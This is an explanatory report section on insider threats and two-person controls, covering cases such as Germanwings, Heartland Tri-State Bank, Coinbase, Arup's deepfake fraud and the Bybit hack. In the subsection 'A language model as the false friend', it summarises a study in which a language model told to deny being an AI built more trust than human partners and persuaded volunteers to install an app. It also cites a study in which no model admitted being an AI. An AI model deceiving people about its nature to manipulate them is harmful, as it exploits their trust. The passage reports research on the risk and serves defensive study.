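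Before the crash, American airlines already sent another crew member into the cockpit whenever one of the two pilots left. According to Pedersen, Canada made the practice compulsory within days of the crash, and the US regulator soon did the same. The European regulator, EASA, only recommended it, but most European airlines adopted it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 European pilots, argued that the rule introduced new risks because the second person was often a flight attendant, who could not fly the aircraft and might not have passed such strict background checks. In an EASA survey, many pilots said that the rule created more risks than it removed, though pilots made up 86 percent of respondents and had an interest in the answer. In late 2016 EASA proposed to let each airline decide whether it needed the rule, and to require a psychological assessment before pilots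 began flying passengers. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

A flight attendant's most useful task in the cockpit is to open the door, which takes no knowledge of flying. An attendant who did so might have been enough to prevent the Germanwings crash, provided Lubitz did not overpower the attendant first. The pilots were right, though, that an attendant would probably miss a subtle error at the controls.

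The objection about access is harder to settle. The rule gives thousands of cabin staff time beside the controls to guard against a very rare kind of pilot. Pedersen cites a count of 416 deaths in deliberate crashes since 1976, not including Germanwings. Attacks by cabin staff left in a cockpit seem to be even rarer, but few cabin staff had the opportunity before the rule. Relying on psychological assessment alone also looks risky, since Lubitz was listed in Lufthansa's records as "100 percent fit" to fly.

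### Compulsory leave

Some thefts stay hidden only if a clerk keeps altering the accounts every day, so a replacement may discover the fraud while the clerk is away. American bank regulators have long advised that people in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks off each year while someone else does their work. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had avoided taking holidays.

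Compulsory leave also separates accomplices for a while, and a temporary partner may notice a broken seal or a missing record. But it offers little protection against a single act of sabotage that needs no concealment. The support for compulsory leave comes from supervisors' experience and from cases like Kerviel's, and those cases don't include frauds that stayed hidden through a two-week absence. Each absence also requires a qualified substitute, which a small water utility may not have.

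### Witnesses in another place

Monitoring by a camera or a remote colleague makes collusion harder because the pair cannot easily threaten or win over the observer. Casinos and drug manufacturers require two people to enter their vaults together and also film the inside. Bunn and Glynn recommend filming wherever staff at nuclear sites handle weapons material, while acknowledging that this may seem redundant. Two accomplices who have agreed to ignore each other's actions would still have to hide them from the camera.

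Every casino in the study named surveillance as its main way of catching dealers who pass chips to an accomplice, but some dealers still conceal chips in their hands under several cameras. A recording also helps only if someone who understands the work watches it. At a power station, footage of a technician closing a valve would look the same whether or not the instruction was legitimate.

An organisation can require several people who live far apart to take part in rare and important acts. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, has split a key for recovering part of the internet's address system among trusted representatives in different countries. At least five of them must combine their shares to recover the key, and a smaller group can learn nothing about it from its shares. Corrupting five people on several continents would be difficult. Assembling them is also difficult,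 so this method is unsuitable for frequent tasks such as adjusting a pump every hour.

Constant surveillance can make staff less loyal. Bunn and Glynn suspect that casino workers who know they are under suspicion become more willing to steal and less willing to report security problems. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Intrinsic Motivation vs. Corruption* (Lambsdorff, Grubiak and Werner, 2023), participants received money from people whose work they then judged. The threat of punishment made participants less likely to accept large payments but did not improve their judgements overall, because some became more conscientious and others became more responsive to money.

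### Duress signals

A duress signal lets a person under threat raise the alarm without the attacker noticing. The signal may be a special code that opens a door and alerts the police, or an innocent-sounding phrase in a phone call.

Pedersen describes a related procedure that a consultant recommends to credit unions. One employee enters the branch alone in the morning while another watches from outside, and the two stay connected by phone. The first employee checks the building, comes back out and gives an agreed sign that all is well. If the sign does not come within a set time, the watcher calls the police. This lets a frightened employee summon help by withholding the sign.

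The procedure is based on practical experience, and Pedersen cites no test of it. An attacker who knows about the sign can force the employee to give it. A more serious problem is that a threatened person may not dare to use the signal. It would have helped the Northern Bank officials only if they had trusted the police to respond without the gang noticing. Employers can build some of that trust by rehearsing the response and explaining it to staff, but the more people who know the signal, the more likely an insider is to reveal it.

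### Rewarding the first to report

Offering leniency to the first accomplice to report gives each a reason to fear the other. The police solved the gold robbery of 1855 this way, more or less by accident, after Edward Agar fell out with a partner.

Even a small risk of exposure can deter people. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) found that the threat of losing everything significantly reduced bribery, although the chance of exposure was only 0.3 percent per accepted bribe, or 8.6 percent over 30 bribes. Telling participants that their deals harmed others had no apparent effect. A partner who might report at any time should increase the risk of exposure, a risk that Schikora's experiment did not include.

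The direct evidence on leniency comes from research on related problems, such as bribery and price-fixing. In *Letting the briber go free*, Abbink and three colleagues studied officials who demand bribes for services that citizens are entitled to. Granting citizens immunity for reporting could reduce these demands substantially, but it worked less well when the citizen had little to gain or the official could retaliate. In a price-fixing experiment that Maria Bigoni and colleagues published in 2012, leniency discouraged people from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. Rewarding those who reported lowered prices to the competitive level.

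Retaliation is a particular danger in a two-person team, because the accused may be working beside the accuser again the next day. Anonymous reporting reduces this risk in a large workforce, and several casino managers told Bunn and Glynn that tip lines were among their most productive security measures. But anonymity gives almost no protection in a pair, since only one other person could have seen what happened. The employer would have to separate the two at once, without waiting for proof.

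Rewards can also tempt people to invent accusations or to lure a colleague into an offence. An employer could limit this by paying only for reports that investigators confirm. It could also reserve leniency for people who come forward before any damage occurs, which would give a worker who has already taken a bribe a way out while the sabotage can still be stopped.

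## How are insiders recruited by payment, romance or long deception?

Recruiters usually win over an insider in steps, and the insider or a colleague can report the approach before any harm is done. The steps can be cheap and quick. An IT worker in Brazil reportedly received less than $3,000 for access that cost one company about $100 million. A civilian at the headquarters that commands American nuclear forces passed secrets for about two months to someone he knew only from a dating site.

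### What people could notice at each stage

A recruiter selects someone with useful access, makes contact and builds trust. An early request may seem harmless, but later the recruiter asks for something the person knows is forbidden. By then the recruiter may have a hold over the person because they have already taken money, broken a rule or shared a secret.

| Stage | What the target could notice | What a colleague could notice |
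|---|---|---|
| Selection | Usually nothing | A stranger asking who does which job |
| Contact | Early questions about work, or pressure to move to a private app | A new contact whom the target avoids discussing |
| Trust | A friend who always has a reason not to meet | The target spending much more time on the phone |
| Small request | A favour that has to stay secret | Questions about matters outside the target's job |
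| Larger request | Urgency, or a reward out of proportion to the task | Broken rules, or work at odd hours |
| Hold | Threats of exposure, or talk of what the target "owes" | Anxiety, secrecy or attempts to borrow money |

Criminal gangs that steal people's savings through false friendships follow similar stages on a large scale. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. Junior staff ask each target about their job, family and daily routine, and drop those who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. Senior staff take over only when the target trusts the supposed friend enough to invest. Persistent doubt therefore offers some protection, because the gangs prefer easier targets.

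Many insiders volunteer rather than being recruited. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. Most of the spies had offered their services, and most of the nuclear insiders had also acted on their own initiative. Money was a motive in seven of the spy cases and five of the nuclear ones, though some of the thieves wanted little. Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium in Russia, hoped to buy a stove and a refrigerator.

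Three of the ten spies had recently gone through a divorce or missed a promotion, and four of the seven nuclear cases came after a pay cut or when a contract was about to end. The cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common such triggers are. But they suggest that workers may be most open to an offer around the time of such events, and a manager usually knows about a pay cut or an expiring contract before a recruiter does.

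### Three offers of money

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. The two had met years earlier, according to Fortune (2020). Kriuchkov flew to the United States and spent several days socialising with the employee. On 3 August he invited the employee to join a "special project", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint. The employee would install malware on the company's network, and Kriuchkov's associates would steal data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid.

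Kriuchkov promised to pay the employee $1 million once the software was in place, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts the offer at $500,000, perhaps because it rose during the negotiations. The gang hoped to extort $4 million. But the employee told Tesla, Tesla called the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August. He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to time served, followed by deportation.

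Criminals had more success at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, where they bribed overseas customer support agents to copy customers' personal details (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Some of the agents worked in India for the contractor TaskUs. The bribes were up to $2,500 per person, according to court documents cited by Brave New Coin. The thefts allegedly began in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025), but Coinbase discovered them in May 2025, according to its filing with the state of Maine, which LexisNexis summarises. The filing lists 69,461 people affected.

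The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, according to Fortune (2025). It also reimbursed customers and ended its contract with TaskUs. Coinbase's results for the second quarter of 2025 included $307 million in costs from the breach, according to CryptoNewz's *India Arrests Former Coinbase Support Agent Over Data Breach*. TaskUs maintains that only two of its employees stole data. Cluley's *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India* (2026) reported that police in Hyderabad have since arrested a former support agent.

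C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment systems. In July 2025, São Paulo police arrested one of its IT workers, days after thieves sent false transfer orders through the company's systems. Police said he admitted selling his password for 5,000 reais and accepting another 10,000 for further help, about $2,800 in all. By his account, a man who already knew where he worked approached him outside a bar in March. One of C&M's clients, BMP, lost about 541 million reais (roughly $100 million), about 36,000 times the worker's reported payments.

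| | Tesla | Coinbase | C&M Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to each insider | $1 million, or $500,000 by another account | Up to $2,500 | About $2,800 |
| What the recruiter wanted | A way into the company's network | Customers' personal details | A password and technical help |
| Loss | None | $307 million in costs in one quarter | About $100 million at one client |
| How it came out | The employee reported the offer | The thefts allegedly went on for months | Police arrested the worker within days |

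The largest offer failed and the two small ones worked, so the size of an offer is a poor guide to the danger. But these three cases can't show that small bribes work better, because news outlets rarely report on a support agent who turns down $2,500. The recipient's income also matters, since a sum that would not tempt an American engineer may be several months' pay for a contractor in Indore.

Kriuchkov's approach took weeks and several meetings, which gave the Tesla employee time to reconsider and tell somebody. The employee reported the offer, and this stopped the plot. He was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record, and a nervous employer might have treated his background as a risk.

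It would have been hard to predict from background checks which of these workers would accept a bribe, and financial monitoring seldom detects payments this small. Employers have more control over what a bribed worker can do. If a support agent can open only the record of a customer who has just called, or if a transfer order needs approval from someone at the client bank, one bribed worker is much less useful to an attacker.

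### The bank president and his unseen friend

Shan Hanes ran Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, a Kansas farming town of about 2,000 people. He had worked at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of its larger shareholders, and had served on committees of state and national banking associations. In 2023 he destroyed the bank by sending its money to cryptocurrency swindlers. Bank Director, a trade magazine, calls the person he was messaging an "unseen friend".

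The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), an investigation by the central bank's inspector general, reconstructs what happened. Hanes made small cryptocurrency payments as early as January 2023, using his own money and some that may have belonged to others. The sums grew. Between 30 May and 7 July he initiated ten transfers from the bank, worth $47.1 million in total, to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name. He then sent the money on to accounts that the swindlers controlled. (Prosecutors counted eleven transfers but gave the same total.)

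That was more than three times the bank's capital of $13.7 million. Heartland raised the cash by borrowing about $24 million from another bank and $21 million from a federal home loan bank. Hanes also asked Brian Mitchell, one of his biggest farming clients, to lend him $12 million. Mitchell later told reporters that he recognised a scam, refused and warned a member of the bank's board. On 21 July Heartland's chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve, and a week later the state closed the bank.

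Hanes's employees had several reasons to object to his transfers. All ten exceeded $1 million, and the largest was $10.3 million. In April 2022, a month that examiners had reviewed, only one of the bank's 16 outgoing transfers was over $1 million. The paperwork named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient, which was odd for a bank that mostly lent to farmers. Six of the ten transfers also broke the bank's daily limit per sender, including all three made after the board cut that limit from $5 million to $3 million on 24 June.

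The bank's two-person rule required more than one employee to take part in each transfer, and the inspector general found that staff had followed it. But everyone who approved the transfers worked for Hanes, and the inspector general concluded that this and his standing in the town had made them reluctant to question him. Federal examiners had described him as a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022, but also judged the bank's controls, including its dual controls, to be sound.

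Hanes's rank made his employees' failures highly correlated, because he could give each of them the same instruction without having to bribe or threaten them separately. A third subordinate in the approval process would have helped only if that person had been unusually brave. Mitchell, who did not work for Hanes, was in a much better position to refuse.

Other weaknesses made it easier for the staff to give in to Hanes. Nobody outside his chain of command had to approve a transfer over the limit, so in practice his employees could waive the limit. The inspector general thought the board might have stopped the losses if the largest transfers had needed its consent. The chief financial officer helped to approve the transfers and was also responsible for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. Filing a report would have meant questioning the officer's own approvals as well as Hanes's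 orders, and the bank filed none until 24 July.

Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 293 months in prison, more than 24 years, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024). His lawyer presented him as a victim of "pig butchering", the swindlers' term for fattening a target with false profits before taking everything, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Bars CEO Convicted of Embezzlement From Banking Industry*. Prosecutors attributed his crime to greed.

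Unlike an operator who carries out a forged order in good faith, Hanes knew he was taking the bank's money, but he seems to have believed that the investment was real and that he could repay the bank. A swindler can get someone to break rules knowingly by deceiving them about the purpose of the act or its outcome.

### Secrets for a romantic contact

David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, became a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska in 2021. The command is responsible for American nuclear forces. Slater had a Top Secret clearance and attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. From about February to April 2022, he exchanged messages on a foreign dating site with someone claiming to be a woman living in Ukraine.

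According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the contact regularly asked him for secret information and flattered him for providing it, calling him her "secret agent" and "secret informant love". He sent her what he had learned at the briefings, including details of military targets and Russian capabilities. Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* also lists American officials' travel plans. Prosecutors did not allege that she paid him, and they have not publicly identified her.

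Slater pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. In October a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000.

Unlike Hanes, who needed other people to process his transfers, Slater could act alone. He learned the secrets in a room full of cleared colleagues and could repeat them from memory at home. A no-lone zone protects a warhead or a safe, but it can't stop someone from repeating what they remember from a meeting. Slater's colleagues probably had little chance to notice the relationship unless he mentioned it.

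Slater had the best chance to stop it. The reporting rules for clearance holders covered both the relationship and her requests. A contact who asks about classified briefings is an obvious warning sign, particularly to someone with decades of military experience. But reporting her would have meant ending the romance, admitting to an embarrassing relationship and, after his first disclosure, confessing to a crime. Reporting her would have been easiest when she asked her first improper question.

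Some people volunteer secrets to someone they like before anyone asks. In a similar case at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, Kevin Luke, a retired Army colonel working there as a civilian, texted a woman he had met online a photograph of a classified email in October 2024. The email gave the date and number of targets of a planned operation. He wrote that the photograph "gives you a peek at what I do for a living", which suggests he wanted to impress her. He received two years in prison, according to CBS News' *Ex-Army colonel who sent classified war plans to woman he met online*.

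### Saboteurs hired through Telegram

Russian intelligence services have hired strangers through Telegram, a messaging app, for arson, vandalism and bombings in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Recruits may never meet the person giving the orders. Most are not insiders, because they have no authorised access to what they attack. Their cases show that a recruiter may need little contact with someone to get them to carry out a physical attack.

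Ukrainian officials said in late 2025 that Russia had recruited more than 800 Ukrainians over two years, about 240 of them minors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, attributed to Russia three attacks elsewhere in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Its count covers all attackers, not only those hired online.

The pay is often modest, and the recruits do not always get it:

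- In March 2024 a group led by Dylan Earl, a young British man in contact with Russia's Wagner mercenaries, burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. His contact complained that he had acted without approval and told him he could not be paid for it. A court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison.
- In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said his handlers had promised him €10,000 and a used BMW. He received a sentence of three years and four months.
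- In March 2025 two Ukrainian boys, aged 15 and 17, were carrying a bomb through Ivano-Frankivsk for a promised $1,700. Ukraine's security service said their handlers set it off remotely. The older boy died.

These recruits were easy to catch because they had little training, used their own phones and left a trail of messages. But both fires did real damage before the police arrested anyone, and a handler in another country loses little when a recruit goes to prison.

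These figures are not enough to calculate a reliable failure or arrest rate. The Ukrainian total mainly reflects people the authorities know about, and nobody knows how many others took money and did nothing, or started a fire that investigators judged accidental. A rate for amateur arsonists would also be a poor guide to power station staff, who have more to lose but can do more damage if they agree.

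### A language model as the false friend

Gaining someone's trust over weeks takes a lot of work, which has limited how many people a recruiter can cultivate at once. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work. They recruited volunteers from a university community for what they called a study of online relationships. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI system, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

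The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The human and AI partners followed the same general plan, based on real scammers' playbooks but without any romance. The researchers told the AI to deny being an AI, and added delays and small typing errors to make its messages look human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and the volunteers then filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted each partner.

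Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished. They gave the AI a higher overall trust score than the human. If they had trusted both equally, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feelings of connection (p = 0.020). Chance is a more plausible explanation for the differences in reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in the partner online (p = 0.085).

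The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, compared with 18 percent (about four) for the human partners. The researchers call the difference significant, but each volunteer dealt with both partners, so its significance depends on how many volunteers complied with both. On an exact test for paired answers, the difference passes the usual 5 percent threshold only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI (p ≈ 0.03). If no one complied with both, p would be about 0.18. The result for trust is therefore firmer than the result for compliance.

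The design limits both results:

- The human partners were not experienced scammers, and chatting was part of their normal work duties. Real criminals might have done better.
- The volunteers had to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time.
- The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had a good reason to think a request from them was safe.
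- The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which may have appealed to different people.
- Installing a free app costs almost nothing and breaks no rule.

Some volunteers became suspicious during the week, but simple excuses usually reassured them. One asked a partner whether he was using AI to write his replies and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Picking out an AI after being told there was one is much easier than spotting it unprompted, but the result suggests that people notice more when they know what to look for.

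Asking a contact outright whether they are an AI is a poor test. In one study, researchers instructed three leading models to play a human, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times per version. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 trials.

Scam gangs already use language models. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on finding targets and winning their trust, the tasks a language model could most easily take over. None of the insiders described a scam that ran without people. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and the gangs kept their most skilled people for the final stage, when the victim has to hand over the money.

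The final stage of recruiting an insider for sabotage is harder than the one in the experiment. The recruiter must get a trained worker to do something the worker knows could be dangerous, or hide the danger from them.

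## Can a forged order or a faked voice get past two people?

An adversary can get honest workers to carry out a dangerous act by hiding the danger from them. If two honest people receive the same convincing false order, both may carry it out, and neither has a reason to stop the other. A second person helps only if at least one of the pair can tell that the order is false. Nuclear forces issue codes to authenticate orders, but many companies still rely on employees to recognise the boss's voice or face.

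### How a missile crew checks an order

President Kennedy once asked what he would have to say to the military's war room to launch an immediate nuclear strike. "How would the person who received my instructions verify them?" he added, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Briefcases* (2018). The military's solution was authentication by code. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe how it works today:

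1. The National Security Agency, which makes the government's codes, issues launch codes in advance. Staff physically carry them to each missile base and submarine, where crews keep them in safes.
2. The president or a military aide carries a laminated card known as the "biscuit". To give an order, the president uses the card to answer a sequence of letters that a duty officer at the Pentagon reads out.
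3. If the answer is right, the officer accepts that the order comes from the president, or from the president's successor if the president is dead.
4. The Pentagon sends the order to the crews, with a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles and targets.
5. Each crew opens its safe and compares the code inside with the one in the message. If they match, the crew prepares to launch.

Both officers in a Minuteman crew must authenticate the order. In the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, which describes a Cold War launch centre, the commander calls out the codes one character at a time while the deputy verifies and repeats each one. This guards against an officer who misreads a character or lies about a match.

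A familiar voice adds nothing to this check. The president would need the card to pass, even on a clear line, and so would an impostor who sounded exactly like him. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the secretary of defense might help confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer at the Pentagon can do this instead. A forger can study the president's voice in recordings but cannot learn a secret code from them. If a code were six random letters, a single guess would have about one chance in 309 million of being right.

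But a genuine order can also fail if somebody loses the code. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 2010 memoir that President Clinton's card was once missing for months.

### What a matching code cannot show

A match shows that the order came from somebody who held the right code, but not that the order is lawful or that the president is sane and well informed, which is what Major Hering wanted to know in 1973. The Congressional Research Service expected doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultations and changes more often than to refusal. Senior officers and lawyers would have to hold those consultations before the order reached the crews.

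A matching code also doesn't prove that the president still wants the attack. Blair and colleagues point out that a president who orders a limited strike might also release codes for follow-up strikes, or a universal code for every missile, in case communications fail. Crews and command posts would then have everything they needed to launch again without another check of the president's identity. If the president decided to stop, the military would have to replace the codes. That often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which are days or weeks from port.

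This scenario has never occurred, and Blair and colleagues use it to argue for relying less on limited nuclear strikes. But the way the codes work makes it possible. Kennedy's science adviser noticed the same weakness in coded locks in 1962.

### When staff trust a face

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in London, about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call where everyone else was a deepfake, an AI imitation of the finance chief or another colleague. He then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, according to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers*. Police did not name the company, but Arup's chief information officer later discussed the theft publicly, according to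 CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*.

A cautious employee might look to colleagues for a sign that something is wrong, but the fraudsters had faked every colleague in view, and all of them seemed to accept the request. The fraudsters had also approached two or three other employees, though police did not say what happened.

Accounts differ on whether the imitations could hold a conversation. A senior Hong Kong police officer said the videos were recorded beforehand and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), written two years later, says they answered his questions. The police version seems more reliable because it comes from the investigators. If it is right, one unexpected question might have prevented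 the loss. A Ferrari executive ended a call from a cloned voice of the company's chief executive after asking something only the real man would know, CIOL reports.

According to a State Department cable reported by *The Washington Post* in July 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor used the messaging app Signal to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Officials told reporters that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Foreign ministers can also check a surprising message through an embassy, whereas a junior accountant may have no similar way to reach the chief executive.

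The best-documented case of 2026 is an American indictment unsealed on 5 November. It accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part in a scheme that stole about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). Police in Spain and Britain have arrested the three men, but their extradition was still pending when prosecutors announced the charges. No court has tested the allegations.

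Prosecutors say the group sought out accounting staff who could approve large transfers. On a phone or video call, an AI imitation of the chief executive told the employee about a confidential deal and referred them to a lawyer at an international firm. The lawyer was another impostor, usually using a real lawyer's name, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*. Looking up the name would usually have shown that the lawyer existed, but not who was on the phone.

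The six thefts that prosecutors describe individually total about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged sum. The victims include two American hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a British financial technology company, which lost $11.6 million.

The lawyer served as a false second person, and the group alledgedly tried to keep victims from consulting a real one. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Soall's handwritten script for the lawyer's part included lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. This suggests that the group saw ordinary office conversation as a serious threat to the fraud.

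A second check did work at a New York investment bank in October 2024, when the back office stopped a payment of about $2.85 million that an employee had already authorised. The published accounts do not include the reason the back office became suspicious. But its staff had probably not heard the false chief executive on the calls, so they could judge the payment without that influence.

In 2019, before fake video was convincing, a manager at a British subsidiary sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a call from someone who sounded like his German chief executive. He became suspicious only when the caller rang again two days later and he noticed that the number was Austrian, according to Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist*. By 2026, 41 percent of corporate security chiefs surveyed by the research firm Gartner reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's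 audio call in the past year. That figure may include failed attempts.

### Several approvers, one false screen

In the largest known cryptocurrency theft, thieves got past a rule that required several people to approve each transfer. The rule protected an account holding much of the customers' money at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. On 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer called to tell him the money was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

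The hackers had gained access to Safe, which supplied Bybit's approval software, and changed what the approvers saw. They had not bribed, threatened or impersonated any of the executives. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the screens showed a legitimate transfer to the expected destination, while the underlying transaction gave the hackers control of the account. The investigators quoted by DL News had found no breach of Bybit's own systems.

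Ten approvers would have been no safer than three if they had all relied on the same screen. This shared reliance puts the correlation in the formula for two people failing together close to 1, even though the executives were honest and did not collude.

Bybit's approvers had a second source of information, the separate hardware device they signed with, but they did not check the transaction's full details on it, according to an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The company also ran an AI system to flag suspicious withdrawals, but another expert told the magazine that such systems look for unusual patterns, and a transaction that authorised people have approved can look normal.

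Industrial operators face the same danger. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the Stuxnet software used against Iran, concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that one version replayed earlier, normal readings to the control system while it interfered with the centrifuges. Two alert operators watching those readings would have agreed that nothing was wrong.

### Two experiments with nurses

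At Arup and in the New York case, the victims thought they recognised the person giving the false order. *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966) suggests that a doctor's title may be enough. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses on duty. He gave the name of a doctor none of them knew, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten.

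The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules prohibited them from acting on such an order by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the dose, which was only sugar, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not have obeyed, so people may misjudge how they would react.

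Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found almost the opposite in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). The caller ordered about three times the normal dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. He used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose.

The difference matters for a two-person rule. If two nurses received the same order and decided independently, the chance that both would obey would be:

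- at the rate in Hofling's study, (21/22)² ≈ 0.91;
- at the rate in Rank and Jacobson's study, (2/18)² ≈ 0.01.

A convincing false order can therefore make a second person almost useless, even if the partners decide independently, because each is so likely to obey. Understanding the task could restore most of the protection, which supports the military's insistence that both members of a pair understand the work.

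The studies can't show how much of the change came from knowing the drug and how much from being able to consult others. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Both samples are small, and neither study tested pairs.

The second result also seems to conflict with Schikora's bribery experiment, in which talking made pairs more corrupt. The results probably differ because both of his officials could profit from the deal, while a nurse and her colleague had nothing to gain from an overdose. So letting partners talk is more likely to help against deception than against bribery.

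### Checks that do not share a source

The simplest remedy is calling back. The person who receives an unusual order ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender through a number or channel that the organisation already had on record. The Arup employee uncovered the theft in roughly this way by contacting headquarters about a week after the first email, but had already sent the money. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* describes a man in Singapore who lost at least 4.9 million Singapore dollars after a video call with a deepfake of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He also discovered the fraud only after sending the money, when he contacted the official whose name the scammers had used.

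Under a two-person rule, the partner who did not receive the order should make the call to verify it. The two would then rely on different sources, and a forger would have to deceive both people. Grid operators repeat spoken instructions back to the sender, but this does not give the same protection, because an impostor can confirm a repeated instruction as easily as a real dispatcher can.

Calling back fails if the adversary controls the telephone system or the directory. It also doesn't protect against harmful orders from a genuine superior, such as Shan Hanes, who would have confirmed every one of his transfers.

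An independent display would address the problem at Bybit. Before the two people approve a command, one would read the main control screen and the other would read an instrument that does not depend on the same software or supplier. At a water plant, the second person could walk to a mechanical pressure gauge. The second display must be easy to understand, and the rule must require somebody to read it, because Bybit's approvers had a separate device but did not check the details.

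Both checks take time, so staff need permission to delay an order without fear of punishment. The Wilson Center notes that a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. An hour's wait usually does little harm to an ordinary payment, but in an emergency it can cause the disaster that the order was meant to prevent. According to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, the system came within four minutes and 37 seconds of a total blackout in February 2021. Operators prevented one by ordering utilities to cut power to customers immediately. If every utility had first called back to verify the order, the grid might have collapsed.

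A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let L be the harm from obeying a false order, D the harm from delaying a genuine one, and f the share of such orders that are false. If the check always exposes a false order, delaying reduces the expected harm when:

f > D ÷ (D + L)

| Harm from delaying a genuine order, compared with obeying a false one | Share of orders that must be false for a delay to pay |
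|---|---|
| One thousandth as great | More than 0.1% |
| One tenth as great | More than 9% |
| Equally great | More than 50% |

These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a rule that suits planned maintenance could be dangerous during a grid emergency. If emergencies were exempt from the check, however, a forger who knew about the exemption would describe every false order as urgent, and the share of false orders would be highest among the ones that nobody checked.

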